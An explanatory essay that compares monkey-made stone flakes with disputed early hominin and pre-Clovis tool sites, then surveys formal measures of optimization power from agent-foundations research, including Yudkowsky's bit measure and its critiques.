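Bearded capuchins in Serra da Capivara National Park in north-eastern Brazil pick up rounded quartzite cobbles and smash them against others embedded in a cliff. They then sniff or lick the crushed surface. Nobody knows why, but they may want the silicon in the dust, or lichen. In *Wild monkeys flake stone tools*, Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016) showed that the broken cobbles include cores and sharp flakes with the characteristics of intentionally made hominin tools.

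The team examined 111 stones, including some they had watched the monkeys drop and others they had collected or dug up nearby. According to the University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are 'not unique'* (2016), about half the flakes had *conchoidal* fractures, the smooth, curved kind that a knapper's blow produces. The monkeys sometimes reused a broken cobble as a hammer, but they never tried to cut or scrape with a flake.

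Long-tailed macaques on an island in southern Thailand provide a bigger sample. They put an oil palm nut on a limestone anvil and hit it with another stone. When they miss or strike too near an edge, a flake may come off. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,119 pieces of stone collected from 40 nut-cracking spots, including 133 complete flakes and 27 hammerstones with flake scars. The hammerstones had lost seven flakes each on average, and one refitted stone had lost 24 in three phases.

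About three-quarters of the macaque flakes had a clear bulb, and a similar proportion had at least one earlier scar on the outer face, so these marks don't distinguish a knapper's flakes from a macaque's.

The researchers compared the flakes with collections from 17 early African sites, between about 3.3 and 1.5 million years old. Most of these were *Oldowan*, the name for the simple cores and flakes that became widespread after about 2.6 million years ago. Individual macaque flakes fell within the range of the hominin ones. As a group, the macaque flakes were smaller and thicker than most, and had less cutting edge for their weight than those from any site sampled.

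To measure the overlap, the team took random samples of Oldowan flakes, replaced some with macaque flakes, and tested whether the mixture differed from the original. They increased the macaque share in steps and repeated this 1,000 times for each collection. According to the paper's results, macaque flakes could make up 30% to 70% of a collection before the difference became statistically significant, but its discussion gives a figure of about 20% to 30%.

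Both figures depend on sample size, so they don't measure how similar the flakes are. Suppose a mark appears on 60% of Oldowan flakes and 30% of macaque flakes. Replacing 30% of an Oldowan collection with macaque flakes would lower the rate from 60% to 51%. Between samples of 30 flakes, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 percentage points, so this drop would go unnoticed, but between samples of 1,000 it typically produces only about two points, and the drop would be obvious. The team limited every sample to the size of the smallest collection, which made the mixtures harder to detect. The test also left out flake size and the amount of cutting edge, on which the macaque flakes differed most consistently.

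### How whole monkey collections differ

In *Flake production*, Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) added another species, the yellow-breasted capuchin. At Fazenda Matos in Brazil, these monkeys stand upright, lift a stone in both hands and bring it down on a nut, sometimes with a small jump. The researchers collected 357 pieces from 11 nut-cracking sites. One large flake had impact marks on both faces and three small scars in a row along an edge. It looked like a retouched tool, but a monkey had probably used it as a hammer, although nobody saw this happen.

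Taken as collections, the flakes of both nut-cracking species differed clearly from Oldowan ones. The monkeys' flakes varied more in size, kept more of the stone's weathered surface and were less likely to have a faceted platform. The angles between platform and outer face were larger, averaging 89° at Fazenda Matos and 81° among the Thai macaques. Monkeys mostly detached flakes from one face of a stone, while Oldowan toolmakers more often turned the core and worked several faces.

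These differences make sense if the monkeys were not trying to make flakes. A knapper has to maintain the core's angles to keep getting flakes from it, while a monkey needs only a stone that still cracks nuts. The 2025 comparison therefore limits the conclusion from the macaques, because although a single flake may be impossible to assign to a knapper or a monkey, a large collection often can be. This is little help at a disputed site with only a handful of good pieces.

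### Flakes made on purpose and flakes left over

Monkeys that crack nuts are agents in the sense used here. They choose a stone and strike with it because they expect the nut to open, and they would presumably stop if nuts opened by themselves. The flakes that come off the stones are an effect of this purposeful behaviour but not part of its target, so the monkeys would probably carry on as before if the flakes stopped coming off.

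The marks of control described earlier can't always separate the two cases. A monkey aims at the nut and hits hard, and the rock breaks in its usual way. Someone who finds only the flakes could correctly infer that an animal had been hitting stones but be wrong about its goal. Moore and Perston's random-flaking experiment raised the same difficulty for whole tools, since a knapper who aims only at single flakes may make a handaxe without planning one.

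Hominins also left waste. Most chips from shaping a tool had no purpose of their own, though each blow was meant to remove something. Proffitt and colleagues point out that some flakes at Oldowan sites may also have come off hammers and anvils during other work. They suggest that long flakes with plenty of cutting edge and prepared platforms are more likely to be deliberate. They add that the more battered a collection is, the more likely that its flakes came from pounding rather than knapping.

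What happened to a flake after it came off the core is better evidence of its purpose. Wear on the edge, cut marks on nearby bones and flakes carried away from their cores all suggest that someone wanted the flakes. So does the choice of rock that flakes well. From about two million years ago, hominins often chose fine-grained stone for flakes and tougher igneous rock for hammers. The monkeys at Fazenda Matos used stones of whatever size and shape were available locally.

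### Pedra Furada

Boqueirão da Pedra Furada is a large rock shelter in the same national park as the stone-smashing capuchins. Niède Guidon and her colleagues began excavating it in the 1970s and reported hearths and quartzite tools, some more than 30,000 years old. At the time, most archaeologists thought the first Americans were the Clovis people, who made distinctive spear points about 13,000 years ago.

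Meltzer, Adovasio and Dillehay gave the best-known objection in their 1994 paper *On a Pleistocene human occupation at Pedra Furada, Brazil*. Quartzite cobbles weather out of the cliff above the shelter, fall a long way and break on the stones below. Over thousands of years, enough falling cobbles would produce some pieces that look convincingly like tools. Eren and colleagues have since strengthened the objection by reporting quartzite cobbles still fixed in a cliff in the park, with clear flake scars where other cobbles had fallen on them.

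Tom Dillehay had excavated Monte Verde in Chile and James Adovasio had excavated Meadowcroft in Pennsylvania, and both argued that their own sites were older than Clovis. It would therefore be hard to accuse these critics of simply protecting the Clovis date. They had good reason to welcome another early site, although they also had reason to worry that a weak one would discredit the rest.

Later excavators replied in *A new late Pleistocene archaeological sequence in South America*, which reports work at the shelter and at Vale da Pedra Furada, an open-air site nearby. The paper uses radiocarbon dates, dates from buried sand grains and an analysis of the stones to argue that people were there more than 20,000 years ago. The open-air site is useful because a stone found well away from the cliff is harder to explain by a fall. But the dates don't show whether people broke the stones, because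 a naturally broken cobble can lie in a well-dated layer.

Agnolin and Agnolin (2022), in *Holocene capuchin-monkey stone tool deposits shed doubts on the human origin*, compared Pedra Furada and other early Brazilian sites with deposits left by capuchin monkeys. CONICET, Argentina's national research council, quotes their conclusion that the sites are the product of monkey activity. If so, capuchins were breaking stones more than 20,000 years ago, although the oldest capuchin tools that archaeologists have excavated are only about 3,000 years old. This gap in the record is not a strong objection, because the monkeys may have arrived much earlier than those tools.

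With three possible explanations, evidence against one does not necessarily favour the one the excavators prefer. Suppose the initial probabilities are 1% that people made the stones, 4% that monkeys did and 95% that rockfall did. If people and monkeys are each 100 times more likely than rockfall to produce such stones, the probability rises to about 17% for people and 67% for monkeys. More evidence of the same kind could never raise the figure for people above 20%, because it does not distinguish people from monkeys.

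Eric Boëda, who led the later excavations, offers evidence that could distinguish human tools from capuchin flakes. Scientific American's *Wild Monkeys' Stone "Tools" Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness* reports his view that the stones are much more complex and varied than the capuchins' "mere splinters", and that they show traces of use on meat and plants. Adovasio thinks the stones are "not even up to capuchin standards". Since capuchins don't cut with their flakes, secure use-wear would be strong evidence that they didn't make these stones. Researchers would have to show that the wear did not come from burial, preferably by having analysts examine the stones alongside naturally broken cobbles from the same deposit without knowing which are which.

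Hearths would be good evidence for the same reason. Alisson (2016), in *Capuchin monkeys produce sharp stone flakes similar to tools*, quotes Tiago Falótico, one of the capuchin researchers, as saying that flakes are easier to attribute to hominins when fires and many cores lie nearby. Critics have argued that natural bush fires could have supplied the charcoal at Pedra Furada. A ring of heated stones would be harder to explain that way than scattered charcoal, provided the stones had not just fallen there.

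### Chiquihuite Cave

Chiquihuite Cave is in the mountains of Zacatecas in northern Mexico. In 2020 Ciprian Ardelean and his colleagues reported about 1,900 limestone artifacts there, in layers dating from roughly 30,000 to 13,000 years ago. They had more than 50 dates, and critics have mostly questioned whether people worked the limestone rather than how old the sediment is.

James Chatters and other archaeologists argued that the pieces were natural. Limestone breaks off cave walls and roofs, and the supposed tools changed very little over thousands of years, as expected if the same rock kept breaking in the same way. The excavators had also found no human bones or clear hearths. They tested the sediment for human DNA but could not confirm any, which is weak evidence against human presence because such DNA often does not survive.

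Eren and colleagues consider one of the most elaborate Mexican pieces, a *discoid core* (a roughly circular stone with flakes removed around its edge), directly comparable to stones from Antarctica. The comparison shows that form alone is not enough to establish that people made the piece. It does not prove that the piece is natural, because the Antarctic example is a different kind of rock and nobody knows how often either place produces such a shape.

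Ardelean's team replied that archaeologists have overlooked limestone tools in the Americas because they expect finer stone. This may be true, since people do use poor stone when they have nothing better, and excavators can easily throw away crude limestone flakes. However, this only explains why such tools might have gone unnoticed elsewhere and doesn't show that these particular pieces are tools. If the industry looks much like natural limestone rubble, the likelihood ratio for each piece is close to 1, and 1,900 pieces from one cave cannot be treated as independent evidence. A cluster of flakes that fit together, or a kind of limestone that could not have fallen from the cave's walls, would be much stronger evidence than another thousand pieces.

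### The Cerutti Mastodon site

The claim from Cerutti, in San Diego, rests on broken bones rather than flaked stone. Palaeontologists found the remains of a mastodon, an extinct relative of the elephant, there during roadworks in 1992. In 2017 Steven Holen and his colleagues argued that hominins had smashed its bones with stones about 130,000 years ago, probably to extract marrow or get bone for tools. They dated the bones by the decay of uranium in them.

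Many of the bones had spiral fractures, which form when fresh bone breaks. Five large cobbles lay among them in fine, sandy silt, and the team thought water gentle enough to leave silt could not have carried them. Marks on the cobbles resembled those on hammers and anvils used in bone-breaking experiments, and some broken pieces of stone and bone fitted together. The unlikely combination of heavy cobbles, fresh breaks and fine sediment is the main evidence for hominins.

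Gary Haynes (not the geologist who studied Calico) replied that heavy construction machinery could have driven over the bones and broken them. Joseph Ferraro and his colleagues compared the bones with those of mammoths and mastodons from other sites and found similar damage where nobody suspected hominins. Trampling and the weight of sediment can break large bones, but they do not explain the cobbles as easily.

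Holen's team answered that mineral crusts covered many of the broken surfaces, so the breaks were much older than the roadworks. This counts strongly against the claim that machines did all the damage, but not against ancient trampling. A later study found traces of bone on two cobbles, in the same places as the apparent impact marks. Burial next to bones should have left traces elsewhere on the cobbles too, so the position of the traces gives some support to pounding.

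The larger problem is that archaeologists have no other accepted trace of hominins in the Americas for roughly the next 100,000 years. Hominins would also have had to reach California through north-eastern Asia, and there is no clear evidence that they lived that far north at the time. Neither gap proves the claim wrong, since a small group could have died out and left almost nothing. But road construction in California would have been unlikely to uncover traces of such a group.

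### Lomekwi 3

In 2015 Sonia Harmand, Jason Lewis and their colleagues reported stone tools 3.3 million years old from Lomekwi 3, west of Lake Turkana in Kenya. They were about 700,000 years older than the oldest tools then known, yet many archaeologists soon accepted the claim. The stones are large and crude, and some of the cores weigh several kilograms. The makers seem to have held the cores in both hands and struck them against an anvil, or rested them on an anvil and hit them from above.

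Background knowledge supported this claim far more than it supported the Cerutti claim. Hominins certainly lived in the region 3.3 million years ago. The Gona tools also looked too skillfully made to be first attempts, so archaeologists expected to find something older. Supporters of the Kent eoliths had used the same argument, and it has the same weakness when applied to the Kenyan site.

In papers published in 2016 and 2019, Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo and Luis Alcalá argued that the evidence for the claim was insufficient. In 2020, Will Archer and others questioned whether the stones were *in situ*, meaning in the layer where they were originally buried. If some had slipped down from younger sediment, they could be genuine tools but younger than claimed. Harmand's team had fitted a flake from the surface onto an excavated core, which connects that flake to the buried stones but does not establish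 how the core got there.

More recent criticism concerns what the makers intended. In 2025, Proffitt and colleagues described the earliest record as sparse and contentious. *Impacted Bones* (2026) says that monkey flakes call into question the assumption that early hominins necessarily made their stone pieces on purpose. Lomekwi 3 is an obvious site to question because its stones show signs of both flaking and pounding. A hominin breaking nuts or bones on an anvil might have accidentally produced at least some of the flakes.

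The known monkey collections do not match Lomekwi 3 very well. In the 2025 comparison, both nut-cracking collections were closer to later hominin tools than to the Lomekwi stones. Harmand also points out that the Lomekwi tools are far larger than the capuchins' flakes and made of denser rock. But the monkey collections differ a good deal from one another, so a much heavier hominin pounding different rock might also produce different flakes. The comparison is therefore evidence against these particular behaviours as a model for Lomekwi, but it does not count against accidental flaking in general.

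Even if every flake there was accidental, the stones could still be 3.3 million years old and hominins could still have broken them. The claim that they made tools deliberately needs the most evidence but currently has the least. Cut-marked bones in the same layer, or flakes with wear from cutting, would help support it.

### Whether surprising dates need more evidence

Archaeologists can accept Lomekwi 3 and reject Cerutti without being inconsistent, even if the evidence from the two sites is equally good. Hominins certainly lived near Lomekwi at the date claimed, but they may not have reached California by the date claimed for Cerutti. Identical stones are likewise more convincing as tools when they come from a campsite than when they come from a gravel bed.

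This reasoning goes wrong when the low prior depends on earlier rejections. For much of the 20th century, many archaeologists dismissed claims of American sites older than Clovis partly because no such site had been accepted. Each dismissal kept the list of accepted early sites empty, which seemed to justify the next dismissal.

Rejecting each site as unproven can be right even when rejecting the whole set is badly wrong. Suppose the chance that people had reached a continent by some date is 1%, and excavators find ten sites, each with evidence three times as likely if people were there as if they were not. Each site alone raises the chance only to about 3%, so an archaeologist who starts again from 1% every time will reject all ten. Together, if the sites are independent, they raise the chance to 99.8%.

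The ten sites may not be independent, though. If all the excavators underestimate how often local rock breaks into tool-like shapes, they have made the same mistake ten times. Excavators also publish their most convincing early sites and rarely write about gravel in which they found nothing, which is the same selection error that eolith collectors made with individual flints.

Evidence other than broken stone can help resolve these disputes. In 2021 researchers reported human footprints about 21,000 to 23,000 years old at White Sands in New Mexico. Critics questioned the original dates, which came from the seeds of a water plant, but later dates from pollen and quartz grains agreed with them. A footprint is much harder than a chipped cobble to confuse with the result of a natural process, and neither falling rocks nor capuchins could have left these. The footprints make a human presence at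 Chiquihuite or Pedra Furada more than 20,000 years ago considerably more plausible. They add little support for the claim at Cerutti, which is more than 100,000 years older, and they do not make the stones at any of the three sites look more like tools.

So critics can reasonably ask for more evidence when a date is surprising, as long as some realistic evidence would be enough. They can show this by saying in advance what they would accept, such as refitted flakes found far from any cliff or wear that analysts can identify without knowing which stones came from the disputed layer. Claimants can also help by publishing the stones they rejected as well as those they kept. Eren and colleagues similarly note that their null model could strengthen the case for a controversial site as well as weaken it.

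## Measuring optimization in bits

An archaeologist with a good sample of natural gravel can estimate how often nature makes a stone at least as sharp as the one in dispute. Yudkowsky's 2008 measure turns a frequency like this into a score. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline. The optimization power of an outcome x is:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome ranked at least as high as x)

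P is the probability under the baseline, so each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well without an optimizer.

Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, and the second best occurs. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result. If 1 natural stone in 10,000 has an edge at least as sharp as a certain flint, the flint scores 13.3 bits. If a better survey of the gravel put the rate at 1 in 100, the same flint would score 6.6 bits.

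Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, works through a less even case in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He ranks the results of three coin tosses by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two heads. One head scores 0.19 bits. Altair measures a change by subtracting one score from another, so going from one head to three adds about 2.8 bits, and going from three back to one subtracts the same amount.

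Scores for independent results add. The chance of scoring at least 2 bits on one puzzle and at least 3 on another is 1/4 times 1/8, or 1/32, which is 5 bits. A machine that solves the same puzzle every day therefore accumulates bits without getting better at it. One can rate the machine instead of its output by averaging the score over the outcomes it tends to produce, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does for actions.

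### Rare outcomes and difficult ones

The score depends on how rare an outcome would be without an optimizer, not on how hard it was to bring about. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely beforehand, setting the switch correctly scores 1 bit.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared outputting 10 million identical binary digits with outputting 10 million that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so it scores 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more strings satisfy the second, so it scores lower, although composing a song takes real work and a few lines of code can do the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. Someone who could only try strings at random would find it harder than the second.

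The formula also does not account for the number of attempts. If a collector picks the sharpest of a million natural flints, it will score around 20 bits against ordinary gravel. Those bits reflect optimization through the collector's selection, but nobody had to shape the flint. To test whether someone knapped it, the appropriate comparison is with the sharpest flints from other batches of a million natural flints. Against that baseline, a natural flint chosen this way typically scores about 1 bit.

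### When a high score is evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* that highly optimized events are strong evidence for the processes that produce them, because the score measures how surprising the event would be without an optimizer. The commenter who raised the 100-bit case described earlier thought this repeated a common mistake about *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming some default hypothesis is true. Optimization power is the negative logarithm of a p-value, with the baseline as the default hypothesis, so the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance corresponds to 4.3 bits.

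The mistake is that the formula leaves out how probable the outcome would be if an optimizer were present, and that it counts both the outcome that occurred and better ones that did not.

Using "at least this good" for both hypotheses corrects only the first part. In 2016, the economist Daniel Benjamin and the statistician James Berger recommended something similar, a "rejection ratio" that researchers calculate before seeing the data. It is the probability that a test rejects the default hypothesis if the alternative is true, divided by the probability that it does so if the default is true. *Frequentstein's Bride* (2017) disputes the use of this ratio as a measure of evidence.

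The commenter's optimizers, which always reach at least 100 bits, show how a pass/fail test can mislead. If a result passes by reaching 10 bits, these optimizers always pass and chance passes once in 1,024 tries, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024. That ratio is correct for someone who knows only that the result passed, but someone who also knows that it scored exactly 10 bits can rule the optimizers out.

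The commenter suggested that the score might still work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. A calculation supports this, assuming that an optimizer, if present, is equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 99 after rounding down to a whole number. If the baseline is spread over many finely graded outcomes, the probability of a rounded score of k under the baseline is 1/2^(k+1).

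| Rounded score | Probability under the baseline | Probability with an optimizer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1 in 16 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 100 | about 20 |
| 20 bits | 1 in 2,097,152 | 1 in 100 | about 21,000 |

Each extra bit doubles the likelihood ratio, so the score rises with the evidence. But the score overstates the evidence by a fixed amount, because the hypothesis of an optimizer of unknown strength spreads its probability over 100 possible scores. In this example, a 10-bit result gives about 4.4 bits of evidence for an optimizer, and a 3-bit result is evidence against one.

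This roughly holds even if the optimizer is not equally likely to get every score. A higher score is stronger evidence as long as the optimizer's probability of each score falls by less than half from one bit to the next. If it falls by exactly half, every score gives the same likelihood ratio. This could happen if most of the knappers were beginners, and their sharpest flints would then be no better evidence of knapping than their bluntest.

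Yudkowsky's formula contains only the baseline probability of an outcome. Bayes' rule also needs the probability under an optimizer, which has to come from knowledge of what optimizers do. The formula therefore supplies less than *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) suggests in criticizing it as a mere restatement of Bayesian inference, applied to a vague idea of an optimization process. High scores are also easy to produce by ranking an outcome first after seeing it, which is a serious problem when nobody knows the optimizer's goal.

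### What the baseline should include

Altair illustrates the choice of baseline with space probes landing on an imaginary planet hidden by cloud. The probes roll a long way from where they land and gather in a few places, because the surface is covered with craters. Someone who expected the probes to stay roughly where they landed would be very surprised, but someone with a map of the craters would not.

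Altair then imagines a rocket that carries samples from this planet back to Earth. Under one baseline, the samples are equally likely to be anywhere in a huge volume of space. Under another, the rocket burns its fuel and can follow only the paths that this energy allows. The more assumptions about the system a baseline includes, the fewer bits a successful return scores. He accepts that there is not always an objective choice of baseline, since the score depends on what one wants to measure against.

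Abram Demski, another agent-foundations researcher, sees a deeper problem in *Meaning and agency* (2023), where he discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline is a friend who turns at random. With ten junctions, three choices at each and a single correct route, random turning would reach the airport once in 59,049 trips, so arriving scores 15.8 bits.

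But Yudkowsky does not believe that his friend turns at random. If he is 99% sure that his friend will arrive, and uses that as the baseline, the arrival scores only about 0.01 bits. To get the larger figure, he has to ignore the fact that his friend is heading for the airport but keep everything else he knows about the city and the car. Demski doubts that anyone could write a general procedure for this without including an "agency detector", because one has to know where the agent is to remove it. He therefore regards the measure as a way to check agents that someone has already located, not as a way to find them.

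A commenter replied that people often manage without such a procedure. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses realizes at once that something has optimized the view. The baseline is what the person expected a moment earlier, so they don't have to imagine the scene without the agent. To judge a known agent, such as a competent friend, one can imagine a typical person in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people can do this, but still doubted that it had a satisfying mathematical version.

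Archaeologists partly avoid Demski's problem by studying stones from deposits older than any toolmaker, as Breuil did with the sand at Belle-Assise. They must still establish whether the same natural forces acted at the disputed site. An unfamiliar machine is harder to assess, because there may be no similar machine known to lack an optimizer.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes another possible baseline, which is the result when the agent is replaced with a reference agent that does nothing. This gives a definite comparison, but the investigator must first divide the system into an agent and its surroundings, and must also decide when to measure the result. An agent that lets things get worse at first in order to improve them later will look bad if the result is measured too early.

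### Whether full knowledge removes the score

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to using any probability distribution. He argued that if the score measures surprise, then learning how an agent works should make its results look less optimized. Someone who wrote an optimization program would have to say it was no longer an optimizer because they knew where it would end up, and with complete knowledge nothing would count as an optimizer.

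One reply was that the score is conditional. It measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was present, so knowing about the optimizer does not change it. Another commenter gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so if the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. Studying the robot's program does not change that probability. If the owner became more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, the score would rise.

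The same commenter offered a version that does not require imagining a different world. An experimenter sets up the untidy room with the robot in it, records the result, and then repeats the setup without the robot. The second run is the control, and natural gravel plays the same role for flints.

These replies answer the objection as Baker put it, but complete knowledge can also make the score infinite. This happens if the owner knows for certain that the room would have stayed untidy, because the baseline probability of a tidy room is then zero. In a fully predictable world, every result would score either zero or infinity. The measure gives useful numbers only if the baseline includes some real variation, such as the variety of stones in a gravel bed, or reflects some ignorance on the user's part.

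Two proposals avoid the artificial baseline. Flint's definition is based on whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance. Demski's proposal replaces the baseline with the observer's actual beliefs. To judge whether Bob is optimizing for some goal, Alice imagines having that goal herself and then learning which action Bob chose. If she would copy his choice, she *endorses* him as an optimizer for that goal. For example, if the goal is to guess how a coin landed and only Bob has seen it, Alice should copy his guess.

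Endorsement gives a yes or no answer instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped that it could at least rank optimizers, since Alice might keep trusting Carol after hearing that Bob disagreed, but not Bob after hearing that Carol disagreed. A commenter found a counterexample in which Yves guesses a hidden coin correctly three times in four, Zoe does so 99 times in 100, and Xavier says nothing about the coin but reveals whether Zoe has made a mistake. Alice will follow Zoe over Yves and Yves over Xavier, but she will not always follow Zoe after hearing from Xavier, so the three cannot be ranked this way.

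Another commenter objected that children are clearly agents, even though adults do nearly everything better and would rarely copy them. Demski replied that children often surprise adults in pursuing their own goals, and that a less well-informed observer would endorse them more often. That seems right, but it requires choosing how much the observer knows, which is similar to choosing a baseline.

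### Why some researchers add utilities

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the optimizer's ranking of the outcomes. This is enough to score a single result, but it can score gambles oddly. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the optimizer. One action produces the middle outcome for certain, which scores 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of the worst and the best, and averages 0.79 bits. The second action scores higher, although its average value is 2 and the first action's is 3.

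The values 0, 3 and 4 are *utilities*, numbers that represent an agent's preferences so that it always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they had such numbers. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every choice unchanged, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A measure of optimization should therefore give the same result after either change.

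Altair now thinks that optimization doesn't require utilities. He says agents need them to choose between uncertain prospects, but a process can move a system up an ordering without making such choices. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that most real environments are uncertain, so comparing optimizers usually means comparing gambles. One can average the bits, but they then act as utilities, and the value assigned to an outcome depends on how rare it is.

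### Weighting the score by utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep Yudkowsky's approach while accounting for how much better one outcome is than another. It measures every utility from the worst possible outcome. The score is the negative logarithm of the fraction of the baseline's expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. In the example, the three outcomes contribute in proportion to 0, 3 and 4, so the best accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits.

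The formula gives the second best of three outcomes 0 bits, whether that outcome is worth 3 or 0.1, because the worst outcome always contributes nothing and the top two account for the whole total. The formula was meant to give the second best outcome a higher score when it is almost as good as the best.

The formula is also sensitive to impossible outcomes, which should not affect the score. If we add a disaster with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero, the three real outcomes become almost equally far above the minimum, so the best one scores 1.58 bits instead of 0.81. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that adding such an outcome makes the score arbitrarily low, but in this calculation the score returns to Yudkowsky's original value.

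Altair's earlier attempt, from 2012, divided the rate at which expected utility was rising by the size of the current expected utility. Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the result, but adding the same number to every utility does. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 is an increase of 100%, but adding 9 to every utility makes it a rise from 10 to 11, an increase of 10%.

### Optimization as shorter descriptions

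John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility with data compression. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things, as Morse code does by using a single dot for the letter *e*. If a model gives an outcome probability q, the best code for that model describes the outcome in −log₂ q bits. If the model gives a finished house a higher probability than a pile of lumber, the house takes fewer bits to describe, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description.

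Wentworth shows that every utility function on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a model of this kind. The model gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In the example, the utilities 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25. The code lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Replacing the worst outcome with the best saves exactly 4 bits, which is the difference between their utilities.

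The average description length has two parts. One is the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the actual distribution P and the model Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. An optimizer can shorten the description by making the world more predictable or by making it more like the model. If it cannot change the entropy, maximizing expected utility means bringing the world as close as possible to the model.

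This is an illuminating way to think about goals, but it does not give a scale for optimization. Doubling all the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles the saving from 4 bits to 8. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the extra bits are just extra units of utility.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, also a researcher in agent foundations, suggested starting with how much an action changes the world, whatever its goal. Let p be the default distribution over outcomes, and suppose an action replaces it with a better one. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility at least as far:

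minimum of D(p‖q), over every distribution q with at least the expected utility that the action achieved

An action that changes a great deal for little benefit gets credit only for the smaller change that would have produced the same benefit. A robot that tidies the room and also rearranges the books at random scores no more than one that only tidies, if nobody cares about their order. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the least disturbance needed to get back to where things started.

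The tidying robot shows how much this measure differs from Yudkowsky's. Garrabrant's score is 3.3 bits if the robot succeeds 90% of the time, 6.6 bits if it succeeds 99% of the time, and infinite if it never fails. The score hardly depends on how rare a tidy room is by default: changing the default probability from 1 in 2,048 to one in a million leaves the score for 90% success at 3.3 bits. Swapping p and q in the formula would give the perfect robot 11 bits, as Yudkowsky's measure does.

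In the order Garrabrant chose, the score mostly reflects how reliably the action prevents what would otherwise have happened. Reliability is an important part of optimization, but it is hard to judge from a finished object, because a single good flint does not show how many blanks the knapper ruined.

### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked in 2023 whether any measure based on utility could behave as well as Claude Shannon's measure of information does. They wrote down six requirements for a score that compares an action's outcomes with the default:

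- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should not make the score jump.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number should not change it.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities should not change it.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score should be the weighted average of their scores.

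Each seems reasonable, but together they leave almost no choice of score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a score meets all six if and only if it is the action's gain in expected utility over the default, multiplied by some positive number. One example is the gain divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities. This gives the certain middle outcome a score of 0.17 and the gamble between worst and best −0.08, reversing the order that bits gave them.

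The proof starts from the averaging requirement. Any distribution over outcomes is a mixture of guaranteed outcomes, so its score must be the average of their scores, which we can call v. Since actions with higher expected utility must score higher, averages of v rank all distributions in the same order as averages of the original utility u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two sets of utilities that rank all distributions alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so v = au + b.

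The requirement that a gain of zero gets a score of zero then fixes b, because the average of v under the default must be zero. The rules about multiplying and adding ensure that v is the same whichever version of u is used. Only the multiplier a remains free, and it may depend on the default distribution and the preferences.

All the measures discussed above therefore fail at least one requirement, unless they are expected utility in disguise.

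| Measure | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's original | no jumps; zero for no gain; higher expected utility scores higher |
| Utility-weighted version | the same three |
| Altair's rate of change | unaffected by adding a constant |
| Wentworth's saving in description length | unaffected by multiplying |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | averaging |

Yudkowsky's measure fails the zero requirement because doing nothing scores above zero on average. With three equally likely outcomes, the average is 0.72 bits. The measure fails the first requirement because a tie changes the score abruptly. If the middle outcome's utility rises gradually from 3 to the best outcome's 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58.

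MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard their theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting all six requirements will be more interesting than expected utility, though it does not rule one out, since a clever choice of the multiplier might still be informative. They suggest giving up one of the requirements, and they think Garrabrant's proposal is promising if one can accept losing the averaging rule. Without that rule, a distribution's score is no longer the average of the scores for individual outcomes, so there is no obvious way to score the one outcome that occurred.

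A reader questioned the two requirements that tie the score to expected utility. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under these requirements the job scores higher, although the robbery may be much harder to carry out successfully. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit, and a difficult crime that pays badly is not very useful.

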